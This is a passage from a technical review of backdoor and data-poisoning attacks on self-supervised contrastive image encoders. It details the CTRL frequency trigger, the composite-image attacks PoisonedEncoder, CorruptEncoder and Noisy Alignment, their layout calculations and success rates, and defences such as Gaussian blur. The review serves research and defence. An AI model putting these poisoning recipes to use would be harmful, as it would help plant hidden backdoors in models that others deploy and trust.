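| 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.40 |

A weak trigger has little influence on the teapot's features. A very strong one leaves so little of the dog in the poisoned images that matching their views no longer forces the encoder to give the dog and the trigger similar features. The best value in between is $\alpha = 1 - \sqrt{\epsilon/2}$, or about 0.78 here.

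The derivation has serious gaps. Linear mixing is a strong assumption about a deep network, and Li and colleagues expect it to hold only approximately, for encoders that map blends of inputs to blends of features. The result is also only a lower bound, so the actual similarity could be rising even when the bound falls from 0.55 to 0.40.

A bigger problem is that the mixed vector does not have length one. If the dog and trigger vectors are perpendicular and $\alpha = 0.5$, its length is 0.71, which is the only reason the sum stops at 0.5. SimCLR's cosine similarity divides by the lengths, so two views with the same mixture have a similarity of exactly 1, even though the dog and trigger vectors are perpendicular. Matching views that both contain the trigger therefore allows entanglement but doesn't force it.

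The model also conflicts with the one-view experiment. If only one view contains the trigger, the same calculation gives $f(r)\cdot f(x^+) \geq 1 - \epsilon/\alpha$, a lower bound of 0.80 for $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. The bound is the same when both views contain the trigger, so the one-view attack should have worked about as well as the ordinary one. It failed, probably because $\alpha$ isn't fixed. The encoder can lower $\alpha$ by learning to ignore the trigger, which improves the match between views when only one has the trigger, but not when both do. If so, the easy-feature hypothesis explains why the encoder keeps the trigger in its features, and the entanglement account describes what can happen to those features afterwards.

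### Measuring entanglement

*Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026) points out that most studies of poisoned encoders look only at the accuracy of a later classifier or detector. Li and colleagues also examined the features directly in a 2022 paper. They took 800 clean images from each CIFAR-10 category, made ten augmented views of each image, and computed the features of all 80,000 views. They then put the trigger on 1,000 other images from all ten categories and found the 100 views with the nearest features to each one. The entanglement ratio is the average share of these neighbors that belong to the target category.

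As Li and colleagues increased the strength of the trigger, the ratio rose to 100% and then gradually fell to 0. The attack success rate did the same, but began to fall later. They attribute the delay to the classifier, which keeps assigning images with the trigger to the target category until they have moved far enough away to cross a decision boundary. The rise and fall matches the shape of the bound. It is also good evidence that a poisoned image must retain some of the dog, whether or not features mix linearly.

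By contrast, the success rate of supervised backdoors rose to about 100% and stayed there as the trigger got stronger. In another test, Li and colleagues put the CTRL trigger on 1% of the images, drawn from all categories, and trained a supervised network until the attack succeeded every time. In a t-SNE plot, the images with the trigger formed a separate cluster, well away from the target category. The attack still worked because the network's last layer can give both clusters the same label wherever they lie. An attacker who poisons unlabeled images can't rely on labels to link the two clusters, so the features of images with the trigger have to overlap with those of the target category.

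In 2023, Li and colleagues estimated the mutual information between the features of clean images and those of the same images with the trigger, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. In supervised training, it quickly fell to its minimum as the trigger got stronger, but the attack still worked. In contrastive training, it fell gradually, and the attack worked best while part of the original content was still present. Li and colleagues conclude that the poisoned images connect the trigger to Rottweilers. The encoder places these images near clean Rottweilers because of the dog in them, and near one another because of the trigger. It then places a teapot with the trigger near the poisoned images, and so near the Rottweilers.

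They also reversed the neighbor test, starting from clean images of the target category and counting how many of their neighbors were poisoned. For MoCo on CIFAR-100, about 31% were, roughly as many as came from the clean target category. This is weaker evidence than the earlier ratio because the poisoned images were pictures of the target category with a faint pattern added, so even an unpoisoned encoder would probably place many of them near clean images of that category. It is more informative that supervised training moved such images away from the category while contrastive training did not.

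The link between the trigger and the Rottweiler class seems to form mainly in the later layers. When Li and colleagues attached a classifier to an early part of a poisoned encoder, its clean accuracy was 64.5%, but the attack success rate was only 15.2%. With the full encoder, the figures were 83.1% and 86.4%. This fits the bridge explanation, since early layers mostly detect simple patterns and encode little about Rottweilers that the trigger could be linked to.

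### Why uniformity works against the attacker

The poisoned images have to stay close together to link the trigger to the category, but contrastive training treats them as different photographs and pushes them apart. In the linear model, a shared trigger adds $\alpha^2$ to the similarity of any two poisoned images. The encoder can reduce that similarity by giving the trigger less weight or by separating the poisoned images along other features. Sun and colleagues argue that earlier attacks relied on alignment to create the link and did not account for this opposing effect of uniformity.

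To test this, they trained SimCLR on CIFAR-10 poisoned by three attacks: the patch attack, CTRL and their own method, BLTO, which optimizes a faint trigger against a simulated training run. Throughout training, they recorded the alignment and uniformity losses on the poisoned images alone. BLTO had the lowest alignment loss, so the embeddings of two views of the same poisoned image matched best. It also had a clearly higher uniformity loss, so the embeddings of its poisoned images stayed closer together than those of the other attacks.

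Sun and colleagues also tracked how similar the average features of images with the trigger were to those of the target category, relative to the typical similarity between categories. This similarity never became high with the patch attack or CTRL, whereas BLTO kept the two groups close. The final success rates followed the same pattern, at 21% for the patch attack, 32% for CTRL and 91% for BLTO.

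These measurements fit the argument but can't isolate the effect of uniformity. The three triggers differ in many ways, and a high uniformity loss on images of one category may simply be a sign that the attack worked. BLTO's trigger may also resemble the target category from the start. *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports that this trigger had success rates of 80% to 90% on CIFAR-10 even with unpoisoned encoders. If it does resemble the category, much of the closeness would come from how the images look, not from resistance to uniformity.

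In their 2022 paper, Li and colleagues varied the batch size from 128 to 512 on CIFAR-10 and found that the largest batches generally helped CTRL, although a larger batch also gives SimCLR more negatives, including more poisoned images to push apart, which might be expected to weaken the attack. They suggest that more pairs per batch strengthen the entanglement. Clean accuracy also rose, so the attack may simply have benefited from better features. A better-controlled test would change only the weight of the uniformity term.

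### The rest of the picture

Even if the encoder links the trigger firmly to Rottweilers, a teapot with the trigger is still mostly a picture of a teapot, and its teapot features make a classifier more likely to predict "teapot". These features correspond to the term $(1-\alpha)f(\tilde{x})$ in the linear model, where they appear harmless only because they average out.

Chen, Gui and colleagues made this the center of their 2025 theory. Let $u$ be the features of a reference image, scaled to length one, and let $v$ be the features of an image from another category with the trigger on it. They split $v$ into a part along $u$, with length $a = v \cdot u$, and a remainder $v_\perp$ perpendicular to it. The similarity is then

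$$\cos(v,u) = \frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2 + \|v_\perp\|^2}}$$

An attack can increase the similarity by raising $a$ or by shrinking the remainder, which holds the features of the teapot. With $a = 0.6$ and a remainder of length 0.8, the similarity is 0.6. If the remainder shrinks to 0.2 and $a$ stays the same, the similarity rises to 0.95. Chen, Gui and colleagues argue that earlier poisoning attacks only raise $a$. In the patch attack, for example, the trigger appears only on Rottweilers, so nothing in training teaches the encoder to ignore a teapot beside the trigger.

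One experiment tested this idea with an attacker who can control the training batches. Besides ordinary pairs, the encoder received pairs that matched a reference image of the target category with a picture from another category that carried the trigger. On ImageNet-100, this attack succeeded 96% to 99% of the time against MoCo v2, BYOL, SimSiam and SimCLR, compared with 34% to 70% for the patch attack. So a trigger in only one view can create a very strong backdoor if the other view shows the target category and the view with the trigger does not. For example, if the trigger is on a picture of a teapot and the target category is Rottweiler, the encoder can't match the two views by ignoring the trigger, because it must also keep ordinary teapots and Rottweilers apart.

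The explanation based on two separate goals is less convincing because, once the features have length one, $\|v_\perp\|^2 = 1 - a^2$, so raising the alignment $a$ and shrinking the remainder $v_\perp$ are the same goal. The useful part of the theory is its claim about which images the attacker should poison. The size of the benefit also varies by dataset. On CIFAR-10, the forced pairs reached 69% to 80%, and for MoCo v2 the result was less than two points above the patch attack.

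### Does robustness make encoders easier to backdoor?

Self-supervised encoders often cope better than supervised networks with adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an image designed to cause an error. They can also be more robust to wrong labels and shifts in the data. Li and colleagues (2022) speculate that this robustness and the vulnerability to backdoors have a common cause. Training makes an encoder give similar features to altered versions of an image, which helps against attacks on a finished model. But if the alteration is a trigger in the training data, the same invariance could draw images with the trigger towards the target category. An encoder might then become easier to backdoor as it becomes more robust.

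They did not test this by varying an encoder's invariance and measuring both kinds of robustness. The comparison with supervised training in their 2023 paper gives the idea little support. On ImageNet-100, three attacks on supervised training succeeded 84% to 98% of the time, while a frequency trigger succeeded 42% to 48% of the time against SimCLR, BYOL and MoCo. On CIFAR-10, the two ranges of success rates overlapped.

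The one-view experiment by Saha and colleagues suggests that invariance can even protect an encoder. When training paired poisoned images with their clean originals, the encoder apparently learned to ignore the trigger, and most of the backdoor disappeared. The effect of invariance therefore depends on which changes the encoder learns to ignore. A defender who knew the trigger could add it to the augmentations, but in practice the defender does not know what it looks like.

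## Triggers hidden in the frequencies of an image

A colored square is easy to see, and a random crop can remove it. CTRL (Contrastive Trojan Learning) replaces the square with a faint color pattern that repeats across the whole image, but otherwise works like the patch attack. Li and colleagues released it in 2022 and published it at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2023.

### Splitting an image into colors and waves

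A digital photograph stores three numbers for each pixel, for red, green and blue, usually between 0 and 255. CTRL first converts these into one brightness value, Y, and two color values, Cb and Cr. The brightness is a weighted average:

$$Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B$$

Cb depends on the difference between blue and brightness, $B - Y$, and Cr on the difference between red and brightness, $R - Y$. Li and colleagues alter only Cb and Cr because people notice small changes in color much less than small changes in brightness.

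The next step, the discrete cosine transform, rewrites each color channel as a sum of waves, from slow to fast. Four pixels are enough to show how. Suppose that their Cb values are 120, 120, 124 and 124. The transform uses four fixed patterns:

| Frequency | Pattern | Coefficient for 120, 120, 124, 124 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 244 |
| 1 | 0.65, 0.27, −0.27, −0.65 | −3.7 |
| 2 | 0.50, −0.50, −0.50, 0.50 | 0 |
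| 3 | 0.27, −0.65, 0.65, −0.27 | 1.5 |

The transform computes a coefficient by multiplying each pixel by the matching entry of the pattern and adding the four results. For frequency 2 this gives 60 − 60 − 62 + 62 = 0, because the row contains none of that wave. The inverse transform multiplies each pattern by its coefficient and adds the results, which restores the original four pixels.

An attacker can edit the coefficients before transforming them back into pixels. Raising just the coefficient of frequency 2 from 0 to 10 changes every pixel in the row. It adds +5, −5, −5, +5, so the row becomes 125, 115, 119, 129. In a longer row, the same wave would continue as +5, −5, −5, +5, +5, −5, −5, +5 and so on.

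In a two-dimensional image, each pattern is a wave running across multiplied by a wave running down, which looks like a soft checkerboard. A block of 32 by 32 pixels has 1,024 such patterns. CTRL divides the two color channels into blocks, raises the coefficients at frequencies 15 and 31 in each block, and converts the result back to red, green and blue. In Li and colleagues' released code, a block is 32 pixels wide, so one block covers a whole CIFAR image. At that size, frequency 15 repeats about every four pixels, and frequency 31, the highest, changes direction at almost every pixel.

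Li and colleagues raise the coefficients by 50 in the poisoned training images. Each pixel changes only slightly because the change is spread over 1,024 pixels. With the scaling used in the example, and the same frequency running across and down, each wave shifts a color value by at most about 3 levels out of 255, and the two together shift it by at most about 6. Dai and colleagues compared poisoned CIFAR-10 images with their originals using structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images. Images poisoned by CTRL scored 0.95, and those poisoned by the patch attack scored 0.88.

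### Why the pattern survives cropping

The wave in the example repeats every four pixels, so any crop at least four pixels wide contains a full cycle. A crop is much more likely to cut off a patch in the corner. A crop of 24 by 24 pixels can sit in 81 positions on a CIFAR image, and only one of them contains all of a patch that touches the corner. This explains why the patch attack failed when Li and colleagues fixed the patch in the lower right corner.

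But cropping does change the pattern, because training enlarges each crop to the original size. Enlarging a crop from 24 to 32 pixels wide, for example, stretches the waves by a third. Li and colleagues used crops that cover between 20% and 100% of the image, which are stretched by a factor of up to about 2.2, so the encoder has to learn a range of similar patterns rather than one.

The trigger consists only of color, but it remains after color jitter. Jitter shifts the colors of the whole image together, so the trigger's colors still alternate from pixel to pixel after the image has become a little bluer or less saturated. Only the conversion to grayscale removes the alternation completely.

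### Faint in training, strong at test time

An attacker may be able to use a stronger trigger at test time than in training. The pattern in the poisoned images is kept faint so that anyone who looks through the training collection is unlikely to notice it. At test time, the attacker only has to get one image past whoever operates the classifier. The encoder is already trained by then, so a stronger pattern can't affect its accuracy on clean images.

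A stronger trigger pattern helps the attack because it has more influence relative to the rest of the image. When Li and colleagues tested SimCLR on CIFAR-10, they kept the trigger's strength at 50 during training and raised it from 50 to 250 at test time, which increased the attack success rate from 36% to 99%.

The paper's abstract reports a success rate of at least 99% with at most 1% of the training data poisoned, but that requires a test-time trigger of strength 250, five times as strong as the one in the poisoned images. At that strength, the two waves can shift a color value by about 31 levels, which an observer could well notice. The main experiments use a test strength of 100, and their best success rate is 85.3%.

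The figure for equal strength is also uncertain. In a separate fine-tuning experiment, Li and colleagues report 67.3% for the same method and dataset at strength 50, almost twice the 36% above. They don't explain the difference, which could come from chance variation between training runs or from some other difference in settings.

An attacker can print a patch and stick it on an object for a camera to photograph. The frequency pattern would be very hard to reproduce that way because its colors alternate every two to four pixels, so the attacker probably has to edit the image file itself.

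### Results at a poisoning rate of 1%

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with three methods for 500 passes over the data, then trained a small two-layer classifier on 50 labeled images per category. They shrank the ImageNet-100 photographs to 64 by 64 pixels, far below the usual 224 by 224. The table gives CTRL's attack success rates, with those of the randomly placed patch in parentheses.

| Collection | SimCLR | BYOL | SimSiam |
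|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.3% (33.2%) | 61.9% (46.2%) | 74.9% (53.1%) |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.8% (4.2%) | 42.3% (6.3%) | 83.9% (4.9%) |
| ImageNet-100, 64 × 64 | 20.4% (10.2%) | 37.9% (7.6%) | 39.2% (5.5%) |

CTRL did better than the patch in all nine comparisons, and by a very large margin on CIFAR-100. Clean accuracy stayed within about 1.5 points of an unpoisoned encoder's. For SimSiam on CIFAR-100, the classifier put 83.9% of images with the trigger in the target category but classified only 52.6% of ordinary test images correctly, so it recognized the trigger more reliably than most real categories.

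At a poisoning rate of 1%, the attacker controls 500 of the target category's 5,000 images on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, the same rate amounts to about as many images as the whole category contains. The ImageNet-100 results are weak even though the attacker controlled a larger share of the category there than on CIFAR-10.

Image size may be part of the reason. If one block covers the whole image, the same increase of 50 spreads over more pixels as the image grows. Each wave shifts a color value by at most about 3 levels at 32 by 32 pixels, 1.6 levels at 64 by 64, and less than half a level at 224 by 224, where rounding to whole numbers could erase much of the shift. If the attacker instead repeats 32-pixel blocks across the image, the pattern keeps its strength. In their 2026 re-evaluation, Dai and colleagues suggest a similar cause for CTRL's failure on ImageNet-100. CTRL's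 results on CIFAR-10 in the same study ranged from 97.9% with SimCLR to chance level with MoCo v2.

The attack can also harm a classifier trained for other categories. Li and colleagues pretrained a SimCLR encoder on poisoned CIFAR-100 images and then trained a classifier for the ten categories of CIFAR-10. It classified 55.7% of clean images correctly, but only 20.5% of images with the trigger. When the second dataset lacked the target category, the errors tended to fall in related categories. With "truck" as the target, for example, many images were classified as "bus", "pickup truck" or "train", much as the patch attack on Rottweilers also affected other dark, stocky dogs.

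### Fewer poisoned images

With SimCLR on CIFAR-100, the success rate climbs quickly at first and then levels off:

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 | 12% |
| 0.3% | 150 | 34% |
| 0.5% | 250 | 59% |
| 0.7% | 350 | 64% |
| 1% | 500 | 69% |

Even 50 poisoned images had some effect, since an unpoisoned SimCLR encoder assigned only about 1% of images with the trigger to the target category. On CIFAR-10, raising the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 1% increased the attack's success rate by 61 percentage points, and a poisoning rate of 0.5% gave a success rate close to 50%.

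The paper gives the rate for that last result as "0.5% (100 out of 50,000 training samples)", but 100 images would be 0.2%, and 0.5% would be 250 images. The 0.5% is more likely to be right because the other experiments also use percentages, so the paper is not good evidence that 100 images are enough.

Li and colleagues also tested whether it matters which images the attacker poisons. Besides choosing images at random, they trained a clean encoder and used it to pick either the images closest to the center of the target category or a spread of images from across it. Random choice worked best on CIFAR-10 for all three pretraining methods. On CIFAR-100, no approach was consistently best. With SimCLR, the success rates there were 68.8% for random images, 78.1% for central ones and 54.6% for a spread.

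Those CIFAR-100 differences may be due to chance. The category has only 500 training images, so an attacker who poisons 500 must poison all of them, and all three approaches would produce the same poisoned dataset. If the experiment worked this way, the gap of more than 20 points shows how much results can vary between training runs.

### Other architectures and full fine-tuning

The attacker doesn't know which network the victim will train. Li and colleagues tested four on CIFAR-10:

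| Network | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 85.3% | 80.5% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 79.8% | 76.4% |
| SqueezeNet | 54.8% | 74.7% |
| ShuffleNet-V2 | 38.3% | 76.2% |

The CTRL paper concludes that the attack is insensitive to the choice of network, which is hard to square with its success rate dropping from 85% to 38% between networks. Poorer features don't explain the drop, because MobileNet-V2 and ShuffleNet-V2 have almost the same clean accuracy, but the attack succeeded twice as often on MobileNet-V2. The backdoor still formed in all four networks, since even 38% is well above the 10% expected by chance.

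A victim may also fine-tune the whole encoder rather than just train a classifier on top, which could overwrite the backdoor. Fine-tuning lowered the attack's success rate from 67.3% to 65.1% at a trigger strength of 50, and from 86.3% to 71.7% at a strength of 100. The backdoor therefore survives light fine-tuning, but the victim had only 500 labeled images, 50 for each of ten categories, and a larger set might change the encoder more.

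Li and colleagues found that when the victim only trains a classifier, both clean accuracy and attack success rise with the number of labeled images per category, as Saha and colleagues had found for the patch. Longer pretraining did not remove the backdoor either. With SimCLR on CIFAR-10, the success rate stayed above 75% when Li and colleagues extended pretraining from 600 to 1,000 passes.

### Gaussian blur

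Li and colleagues trained their encoders with cropping, mirroring, color jitter and grayscale conversion, but without Gaussian blur, which researchers often leave out for tiny images. Blur is CTRL's main weakness, and the standard SimCLR and MoCo v2 recipes for ImageNet include it.

Sun and colleagues tested this on ImageNet-100, with the nautilus, a shellfish, as the target category. Without blur, CTRL had a success rate of 35.6%. When they added blur to the victim's augmentations, the rate fell to 1.0%, the same as for an unpoisoned encoder.

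Chen, Gui and colleagues made the same comparison on CIFAR-10 with four pretraining methods. In the runs with blur, they applied it to half of the views.

| Method | Success rate with blur | Success rate without blur |
|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 11.2% | 40.1% |
| BYOL | 13.4% | 67.9% |
| SimSiam | 13.4% | 68.5% |
| SimCLR | 22.0% | 81.1% |

With blur, three of the four results are close to the chance level of 10%. The attacker also had more poisoned images than usual. Chen, Gui and colleagues give the poisoning rate as 0.5%, but their roughly 2,500 poisoned images are 5% of CIFAR-10, or half of the target category.

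Blur works so well because it replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbors, so the ups and downs of a fast wave cancel out. For example, a blur that gives half the weight to the pixel itself and a quarter to each neighbor reduces the repeating wave +5, −5, −5, +5 to ±2.5. It removes a faster wave that alternates between +5 and −5. The gentle step from 120 to 124 in the original row remains, as 120, 121, 123, 124.

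For a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ pixels, a checkerboard wave that repeats every $P$ pixels in both directions keeps this fraction of its strength:

$$e^{-4\pi^2\sigma^2/P^2}$$

A blur with $\sigma = 1$ leaves CTRL's slower wave with 11% of its strength and its faster wave with practically none. A wave that repeats every 16 pixels, closer to the scale of an object's outline, keeps 86%. Chen, Gui and colleagues draw $\sigma$ at random between 0.1 and 2, so some blurred views keep almost all of the trigger and others lose it completely. Enlarging a crop before blurring it also protects the trigger a little. If the crop covers half of the image, the slower wave keeps about a third of its strength at $\sigma = 1$.

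The victim's test images aren't blurred, so the attack must fail because the encoder never learns the trigger properly. One likely reason is that fewer positive pairs show the trigger in both views. Without blur, 80% of views keep the trigger, so 64% of pairs show it in both views and 32% in only one. If blur removes it from half of the views that would otherwise keep it, only 16% of pairs show it in both views and 48% in only one. Pairs with the trigger in only one view reward the encoder for ignoring it, as the one-view experiment with the patch suggested. These figures exaggerate the effect somewhat, because a mild blur leaves part of the pattern in place.

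Blur probably also has a broader effect, because it is applied to clean images too. Matching sharp views with blurred ones across the whole collection teaches the encoder to pay less attention to fine color detail. This fits the finding in *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* that faint triggers work poorly when they resemble the changes made by augmentation. None of these experiments separates the two effects.

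Random noise is less effective than blur because it adds to the fine detail without averaging the pattern away. When Li and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the training images, CTRL's success rate stayed high up to a noise level of 16 out of 255. At 25, it dropped to 16%, but clean accuracy also fell by 2.1 points. Blur raised accuracy by 2 to 3 points in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Chen, Gui and colleagues, but lowered it by almost 3 points in the ImageNet-100 test of Sun and colleagues.

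JPEG compression may weaken the trigger for a similar reason. It uses the same kind of color split and cosine transform, and it saves space mainly by storing fine detail less precisely, especially in color. Many websites recompress uploaded pictures, so part of the pattern could be gone before anyone collects the image.

An attacker could try to get around blur by using a lower-frequency trigger. Li and colleagues note that lower frequencies make the attack more effective but also easier to see, so the attacker would lose some of the stealth that distinguishes CTRL from a patch and helps it against several detectors. Still, a faint trigger can survive blur. In the same ImageNet-100 test that reduced CTRL's success rate to 1.0%, the optimized trigger of Sun and colleagues had a success rate of 99.1%.

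## Composite images designed around random cropping

The patch attack and CTRL both add the trigger to photographs of the target category, so a view that shows the trigger usually also shows part of the Rottweiler. Li and colleagues call CTRL's approach "symmetric alignment" because the trigger remains in both views. Composite attacks instead put the dog and the trigger in separate parts of one image. One random crop may then show only the dog and another only the trigger, and training pulls the features of the two crops together.

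### Joining two pictures

*PoisonedEncoder* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2022) was the first to use composites for an attack without a trigger. The attacker chooses one image in advance, called the target input, and a wrong category for it. For example, the attacker may want a traffic-sign classifier to label one specific photograph of a stop sign as a speed limit sign. The attacker does not alter the photograph.

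Let $t$ be the target input, $R$ the set of reference images, and $f_P$ the encoder that the victim gets by training on the clean images plus a set $P$ of poisoned ones. The attacker wants the set $P$ that maximizes

$$\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} \mathrm{sim}\big(f_P(t),\, f_P(r)\big)$$

Solving this directly would require the attacker to work out how each change to $P$ alters the trained encoder, without knowing the clean images, the network or the loss. Liu and colleagues instead join the target input to a reference image, side by side or one above the other. When one crop of the composite shows the target input and another shows the reference image, the victim's ordinary training raises the similarity that the attacker wants to maximize.

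The experiments used SimCLR to train encoders on CIFAR-10 or Tiny-ImageNet, a set of 100,000 small photographs. All images were 32 by 32 pixels. The attacker had 50 reference images and a poisoning rate of 1%. Each trial had one target input, and the table shows how many of ten trials succeeded.

| Classifier's task | Encoder trained on CIFAR-10 | Encoder trained on Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 8 | 7 |
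| Faces with and without masks | 9 | 10 |
| Satellite images | 5 | 4 |

For everyday objects and the CIFAR-10 encoder, placing the two pictures side by side raised the average similarity between the target input and the reference images from 0.18 to 0.69. Liu and colleagues also tried an older attack that blends the two pictures into one. It raised the similarity only to 0.46 and succeeded in five trials instead of eight. This fits the cropping explanation, because every crop of a blended image shows both pictures, so the encoder can match two crops without linking one picture to the other.

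The attack often failed when the classifier was bad at recognizing the target category. It succeeded every time for most categories of everyday objects, but in only one of nine trials for dogs. The classifier recognized just under half of ordinary dog pictures, compared with an average of about 72% for the easier categories. Training ties the target input to the reference images, so the attack also depends on the classifier recognizing those images.

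Liu and colleagues turned the method into a backdoor by replacing the single target input with 500 pictures from other categories, each carrying a trigger patch of 10 by 10 random pixels. They joined these to 50 reference images of airplanes. With an encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10, the classifier for everyday objects labeled an average of 96.5% of images with the trigger as "airplane" over ten trials. The patch covers about a tenth of a 32 by 32 image, twice the share that the square covered in the original patch attack.

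### Calculating the best layout

An attacker with only a few reference photographs has to reuse them. If the attacker makes 650 composites from three photographs of Rottweilers on lawns, the same three lawns recur, and the encoder may link the trigger to the lawns. Zhang and colleagues avoid this in CorruptEncoder by cutting the dog out of its photograph by hand. They paste it onto a random picture of a place, such as a street or a kitchen, and put the trigger elsewhere in that picture.

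The layout determines how often cropping separates the dog from the trigger. Suppose the object measures $o_w \times o_h$ pixels, the whole canvas $b_w \times b_h$, and the trigger is a square with sides of $l$ pixels. Both crops are squares with sides of $s$ pixels. The upper-left corner of a crop can move over an area of $(b_w - s)(b_h - s)$ without the crop leaving the canvas. The probability that the first crop lies entirely inside the object is therefore

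$$p_1(s) = \frac{(o_w - s)(o_h - s)}{(b_w - s)(b_h - s)}$$

as long as the crop is no bigger than the object. The second crop has to contain the whole trigger and no part of the object. If its corner can move $m_w$ pixels horizontally and $m_h$ pixels vertically under those conditions, the probability is

$$p_2(s) = \frac{m_w\, m_h}{(b_w - s)(b_h - s)}$$

Zhang and colleagues maximize the product of the two, averaged over all crop sizes up to the shorter side $S$ of the canvas:

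$$p = \frac{1}{S}\int_0^S p_1(s)\,p_2(s)\,ds$$

For example, a 100 by 100 pixel object fills the left end of a canvas 200 pixels wide and 100 high, a 40 by 40 trigger sits in the middle of the right half, and crops are 60 by 60. A crop can start at 140 horizontal and 40 vertical positions. It stays inside the object at 40 of the horizontal positions and any vertical one, so $p_1 = 40/140$, or about 0.286. To contain the trigger, it must start within a range of 20 pixels in each direction, so $p_2 = (20 \times 20)/(140 \times 40)$, or about 0.071. The product $p_1 p_2$ is about 0.020.

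The table compares this canvas with a narrower and a wider one. The last column averages over all crop sizes.

| Canvas width | First crop inside the object | Second crop shows only the trigger side | Both, for crops of 60 pixels | Both, averaged over crop sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.444 | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 |
| 200 | 0.286 | 0.071 | 0.020 | 0.011 |
| 300 | 0.167 | 0.042 | 0.007 | 0.005 |

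The strip beside the dog on the narrow canvas is only 50 pixels wide, so any 60-pixel-wide crop that contains the trigger also includes part of the dog. Too many crops on the wide canvas contain only empty background.

Zhang and colleagues proved that the best side-by-side layout puts the object at one end of a canvas no taller than the object, with the trigger in the middle of the remaining area. They found numerically that the canvas should be about twice as wide as the object, and the attack success rate in their experiments also peaked at that ratio. In the main experiments, they varied the trigger's position randomly around the middle of its area, which makes the images less uniform and so harder to detect.

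Pairs that separate the dog from the trigger are rare even with the best layout. The formula counts only pairs whose first view shows the dog and whose second shows the trigger, and including the reverse case doubles the average to about 2% of pairs. With 650 poisoned images and 200 passes over the data, that gives roughly 2,800 useful pairs during training. The real number depends on the victim's cropping, which usually draws a crop's area at random, not its side length. For instance, a 60-by-60-pixel crop covers 18% of the 200 by 100 canvas, just below the 20% minimum that Chen, Gui and colleagues use.

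### Results with three reference images

Zhang and colleagues gave the attacker three reference images and 650 poisoned images, a poisoning rate of 0.5%. The victim trained MoCo v2 on ImageNet-100, and the trigger was a 40-by-40 patch of random pixels. The table gives attack success rates, averaged over three trials, for classifiers trained on four tasks.

| Classifier's task | Patch attack | CTRL | PoisonedEncoder | CorruptEncoder |
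|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 | 5.5% | 28.8% | 76.7% | 96.2% |
| 100 other ImageNet categories | 14.3% | 20.5% | 53.2% | 89.9% |
| Pet breeds | 4.6% | 35.4% | 45.8% | 72.1% |
| Flowers | 1.0% | 18.0% | 44.4% | 89.0% |

The patch attack and CTRL did much worse, although they had 650 reference images and CorruptEncoder had three. The pet and flower datasets may not contain 650 suitable images, so Zhang and colleagues duplicated pictures where necessary. CorruptEncoder did not lower clean accuracy on ImageNet-100, which was 69.6% with the attack and 69.3% without it.

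With the same three reference images, PoisonedEncoder's results varied more by target. Among the 100 other ImageNet categories, it reached 61% for the komondor, a dog with a corded white coat, but only 7.3% for the Rottweiler. CorruptEncoder reached 99.4% and 90.6%, respectively. Zhang and colleagues attribute PoisonedEncoder's instability to its repeated backgrounds. That is plausible, but CorruptEncoder also uses a different layout, so the comparison can't separate the two effects.

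CorruptEncoder still worked when the pretraining photographs did not center on a single object. Its success rate was 93.4% after pretraining on MSCOCO, which contains everyday scenes with several objects, and 93.2% after pretraining on SUN397, which contains pictures of places.

*TraceGuard* (2026) reports a much less favorable result for CorruptEncoder. When both attacks were transferred to a model trained on captioned images, CorruptEncoder succeeded 0.02% of the time and PoisonedEncoder 100%. However, the captions contained category names, so the trigger could be linked to a category through the text as well as through cropping.

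### Making the reference objects easier to recognize

With only three reference objects, a single unusual dog has a large effect on the attack. If the victim's classifier misclassifies that dog as another breed, it will probably misclassify images with the trigger the same way. Linking the object to the trigger can also move the object's features away from those of the rest of its category.

CorruptEncoder+, an extension in the same paper, tries to hold the reference object in place. Let $f_o$, $f_e$ and $f_c$ be the features of the reference object, of the trigger, and of the center of the target category. The attacker now wants to maximize

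$$\mathrm{sim}(f_o, f_e) + \lambda\,\mathrm{sim}(f_o, f_c)$$

The attacker has no access to the victim's loss, so can set the weight $\lambda$ only by choosing the mix of poisoned images. Most of these images combine an object with the trigger. The remaining fraction, $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, combine a reference image with another picture of the target category and contain no trigger. Training on random crops of these images pulls the reference image's representation towards those of more typical members of its category.

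With $\lambda = 1/4$, 130 of the 650 poisoned images are of the second kind. On the pet breeds, the weakest task for the original attack, one additional picture of the target category raised the success rate from 72.1% to 79.7%. Five raised it to 93.6% and ten to 97.9%. Success with five additional pictures fell to 88.4% when 390 of the 650 images lacked the trigger.

### Noisy Alignment

In 2025, Chen, Gui and colleagues went back to whole photographs. In their attack, Noisy Alignment, the attacker puts the trigger on a picture from any category, called a shadow image, and joins it to a reference image. For example, a teapot with the trigger may be joined to one picture of a Rottweiler, and a panda with the trigger to another. Liu and colleagues had used almost the same composite in their 2022 backdoor experiment. Chen, Gui and colleagues added a reason for using it and a calculation of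 the layout.

The reason builds on the split described earlier, in which the features of the teapot with the trigger have a part of length $a$ along the Rottweiler direction and a remainder $v_\perp$. Matching the shadow image to the reference image minimizes

$$L = 1 - \frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2 + \|v_\perp\|^2}}$$

The derivatives show how training can reduce this loss:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = -\frac{\|v_\perp\|^2}{(a^2 + \|v_\perp\|^2)^{3/2}}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \|v_\perp\|} = \frac{a\,\|v_\perp\|}{(a^2 + \|v_\perp\|^2)^{3/2}}$$

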